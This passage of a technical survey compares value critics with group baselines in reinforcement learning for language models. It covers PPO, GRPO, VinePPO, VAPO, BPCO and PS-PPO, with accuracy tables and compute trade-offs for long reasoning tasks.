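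How fast the noise grows with length depends on whether rewards come once per response or after every action. Wei and colleagues show that when the whole response earns one reward between 0 and 1, the variance of the plain REINFORCE estimate has an upper limit proportional to the number of actions $H$. If every action earns its own reward and these add up, the limit is proportional to $H^3$, so doubling the length multiplies it by eight instead of two. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that reducing variance is essential in PPO's original settings, robot tasks and Atari games, because rewards there accumulate and the totals vary a lot. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.) Preference training usually has one score at the end, so this argument for a critic is weaker there.

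### Finer rewards and coarser actions

A developer can also spread a preference reward over the tokens. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

DPO trains a policy to approximate $\pi^*$, so each term of the sum can serve as a reward for one token without new human labels. Accurate rewards already show which tokens helped, so a critic adds less. If the rewards are wrong, they misdirect training at every token, and a critic can't correct them because it learns to predict the same rewards.

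Another option is to treat several tokens as one action. A 1,000-token response split into groups of 20 has 50 actions, so at any $\lambda$ below 1, the final reward counts as much for the first action as it would in a 50-token response. The critic also has to estimate value accurately at only 50 points. But all the tokens in a group share the same credit, so this works best when the groups follow natural units such as sentences or steps in an argument.

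### How accurate are critics in practice?

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured a critic's errors directly. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, rewarding correct answers. They estimated the true value of a partial solution by having the policy complete it 256 times and taking the share of correct answers, which has a standard error of at most 0.03.

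With the larger model on MATH, the critic often assigned high values to hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones. Even late in training, only about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. Its errors grew toward the end of a solution, perhaps because it had memorized common openings and later steps vary more. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at identifying the highest-value step among five sampled next steps.

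Standard diagnostics had not revealed this. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards, which normally counts as a good fit. But a critic can probably explain that much largely by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which a group baseline also does. Token-level credit needs a critic to compare two ways of continuing the same solution, which is much harder.

Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with sampling. Their method, VinePPO, generates nine completions from each step of a solution and averages their rewards. It uses the change in this average from one step to the next as the advantage of every token in the step. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, and they ranked the five next steps much better than the critic did, so measurement noise can't explain the critic's failure.

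VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets. The researchers tuned PPO extensively and used the same settings for VinePPO, so this is good evidence that better credit assignment helps. It is weaker evidence that VinePPO is efficient, because the researchers gave every method the same number of training responses but didn't count VinePPO's extra completions. For a solution with ten equal steps, generating nine completions from the start of each step produces about 50 times as much text as the solution itself.

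Fast generation programs made this practical. Each round of VinePPO took up to twice as long as a round of PPO with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one, but VinePPO needed fewer rounds. It reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and a third with the smaller. This speedup may not carry over to long responses. If steps stay the same length, doubling the response's length doubles both the number of starting points and the average length of a completion, so the amount of extra text quadruples.

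### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues tried to repair the critic instead. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO, its answers quickly became much shorter and less accurate. They traced this to two common practices.

One source of bias is starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give partial ones lower scores the less complete they are. The copied critic's predictions therefore rise as the text grows, even when the response isn't getting better. GAE counts the rises from each token onward toward that token's advantage, so the earliest tokens get the largest false advantages. Yuan and colleagues removed this bias with *value pretraining*, in which they froze the policy, let it generate responses, and trained the critic to predict the rewards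 before updating the policy.

The second practice is using the same $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages and the critic's training targets. Many PPO programs train the critic to predict its old prediction plus the GAE advantage. At $\lambda=0.95$, the actual reward has little weight in the target for an early token in a long response, which consists almost entirely of the critic's own earlier predictions. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic, so that it learned from the final reward at every position, and varied $\lambda$ only for the policy. The table gives accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with up to 8,000 tokens of context.

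| Method | λ for the policy | λ for the critic | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| PPO with value pretraining | 0.9 | 1 | 34.3 |
| PPO with value pretraining | 0.95 | 1 | 41.3 |
| PPO with value pretraining | 0.99 | 1 | 41.9 |
| PPO with value pretraining | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | | | 35.8 |

PPO did worse than GRPO at $\lambda=1$ and did better only when the policy also used the critic's later predictions. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue experiments, however, $\lambda=1$ gave the highest reward. The noise from thousands of later tokens seems to justify some bias, provided the critic is good enough. With a 16,000-token context, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%, but GRPO was slightly ahead on a test of graduate-level science questions, 49.4% to 48.8%.

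The critic's starting point matters less in preference training. Zheng and colleagues found that PPO converged to similar results whether the critic began as a copy of the reward model or of the supervised model. In a short reply, the false advantages have fewer tokens over which to build up, and the final reward reaches the early tokens more easily.

### Repaired critics against group baselines

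*VAPO*, by Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), builds on these repairs. It also adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $L$ of each response:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage is then roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of the response's length. VAPO sets $\alpha$ to 0.05, which makes this weight about two in a billion, so the advantages of early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME after removing one component at a time.

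| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ for policy and critic | 33 |
| Without adjusting λ to length | 45 |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| With one response per prompt instead of 16 | 55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

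The critic-free runs used for comparison started from the same Qwen base model. DeepSeek's GRPO run reached 47%, and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, reached 50%. VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO doesn't measure the value of the critic alone, because VAPO also imitates correct answers. Without that component, the lead shrinks to 4 points. Generating 16 responses per prompt also helped VAPO, so a critic and a group of responses can be useful together.

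In a simpler case, Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO with $\lambda=1$, which replaces GAE's mixture with the observed reward. According to Yue and colleagues, it only matched GRPO and DAPO. This fits the earlier table, in which a critic used only as a baseline did no better than a group baseline.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) developed BPCO, a recipe for getting a critic to do as well as a group while using only one response per prompt. They used the same 1,460 solvable problems as the earlier trust-region test. With a critic and $\lambda=1$, training again collapsed under clipping but not under a limit on the absolute change in probability, so some failures that seem to be caused by the critic may come from clipping.

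Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made training unstable again because the critic's errors entered the advantages. The critic was predicting rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and restricting its predictions to that range fixed the instability. BPCO also trains the critic on the final reward and adjusts $\lambda$ to length. It doesn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation, a common step that turns small leftover errors into large updates once the policy solves nearly everything.

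BPCO with one response per prompt beat Dr. GRPO with 16 on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. Both used the same total number of responses, so BPCO could cover 16 times as many prompts in each round. BPCO matched or beat Dr. GRPO across models of up to 30 billion parameters. It also improved learning when the reward came from grading against a written rubric, which is closer to preference training than checking a final answer.

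### Showing the critic the answer

A critic is used only during training, so it can be given information that the policy can't. This adds no bias at $\lambda=1$ as long as the information doesn't depend on the token being chosen. A reference answer meets this condition, but later parts of the same response don't.

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model, using $\lambda=1$ throughout. On a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, an ordinary critic beat the group mean, and a critic given the answers did better still. On a task that involved predicting what a program does, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean, and a critic given the other three responses to the prompt, with their rewards, beat both.

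Giving the critic the answer helped most on Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell per turn over as many as 32,768 tokens. An ordinary critic must almost solve the puzzle itself to judge a half-finished grid, while a critic with the solution only has to compare the two. Preference training has no solution to give the critic, but it can provide a rubric or the other responses to the same prompt. Using the other responses gives finer credit, but it requires sampling a group, so the critic no longer has the advantage of needing only one response per prompt.

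### Cheaper updates without a critic

In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) reduce the resources needed for critic-free training by computing gradients for only the first part of each response. They found that a solution's outcome is often settled early. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, 83% of the solutions that ended correctly already had at least an 80% chance of success at the halfway point, and 93% had at least that chance at the three-quarter point.

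Ignoring the later tokens would bias the gradient. PS-PPO therefore picks a random cutoff for each response and gives more weight to the tokens it keeps. If a token falls before the cutoff a quarter of the time, it counts four times as much when it does. The average update is the same as with the full response, but individual updates are somewhat noisier. PS-PPO chooses its cutoffs to keep that noise low, retaining more text where the outcome is still uncertain.

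On mathematics, PS-PPO was about as accurate as the best critic-free methods and cut the time for each update by 33% to 45%, not counting generation. Hwang and Kim also used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HH prompts with a learned reward model. The model reached a reward of 7.00 with PS-PPO, 7.12 with DAPO and 5.94 with RLOO. Across this task and another with a learned reward, training took an average of 4.4 hours with PS-PPO and 11.3 with DAPO. Hwang and Kim didn't compare PS-PPO with PPO or any other method with a critic, or have anyone judge the responses.

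PS-PPO still gives every token the same advantage in expectation, so it does not solve the credit assignment problem. It saves the most time when updates take up much of training, and much less when generation takes up most of it.

### Length, batch size and the price of a response

In a simulated pendulum task, Wei and colleagues looked for the batch size at which GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. It was 4 episodes when each lasted 5 actions, 256 when each lasted 25, and 65,536 when each lasted 200. On a harder task with a simulated runner and 200 actions per episode, PPO versions that relied less on the critic were still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 episodes.

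They also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to complete tasks in a computer terminal. Each attempt could run to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, with a single reward at the end. PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the two tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). But at 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time. These figures come from one training run per setting, and PPO's critic could see the hidden tests that determined the reward.

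Generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's computing time in this experiment. *PEARL* (2026) reports a similar share, 81.8% of the running time, for a model learning to fix software, even with four times as many GPUs for generation as for training. When generation takes most of the time, training a critic as well adds relatively little, and it saves time overall if it reduces the number of attempts needed. A developer who can use very large batches gains less from a critic, because averaging over many attempts removes the same noise.

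The critic-free results are therefore most reliable for the kind of preference training that Ahmadian and colleagues studied, where replies are a few dozen tokens long, each reply gets one score at the end, and extra samples take little compute. The case for a critic is strongest for long tasks where either each attempt takes a lot of compute and batches are small, or each prompt gets only one attempt. Intermediate rewards strengthen that case if they accumulate and vary, but not if they already give each token accurate credit. All these cases need a repaired critic, because ordinary PPO collapsed on long reasoning. Long conversations and multi-step tasks favor a critic because of their length, but preference training on them lacks the reference answers that made several of these critics accurate.
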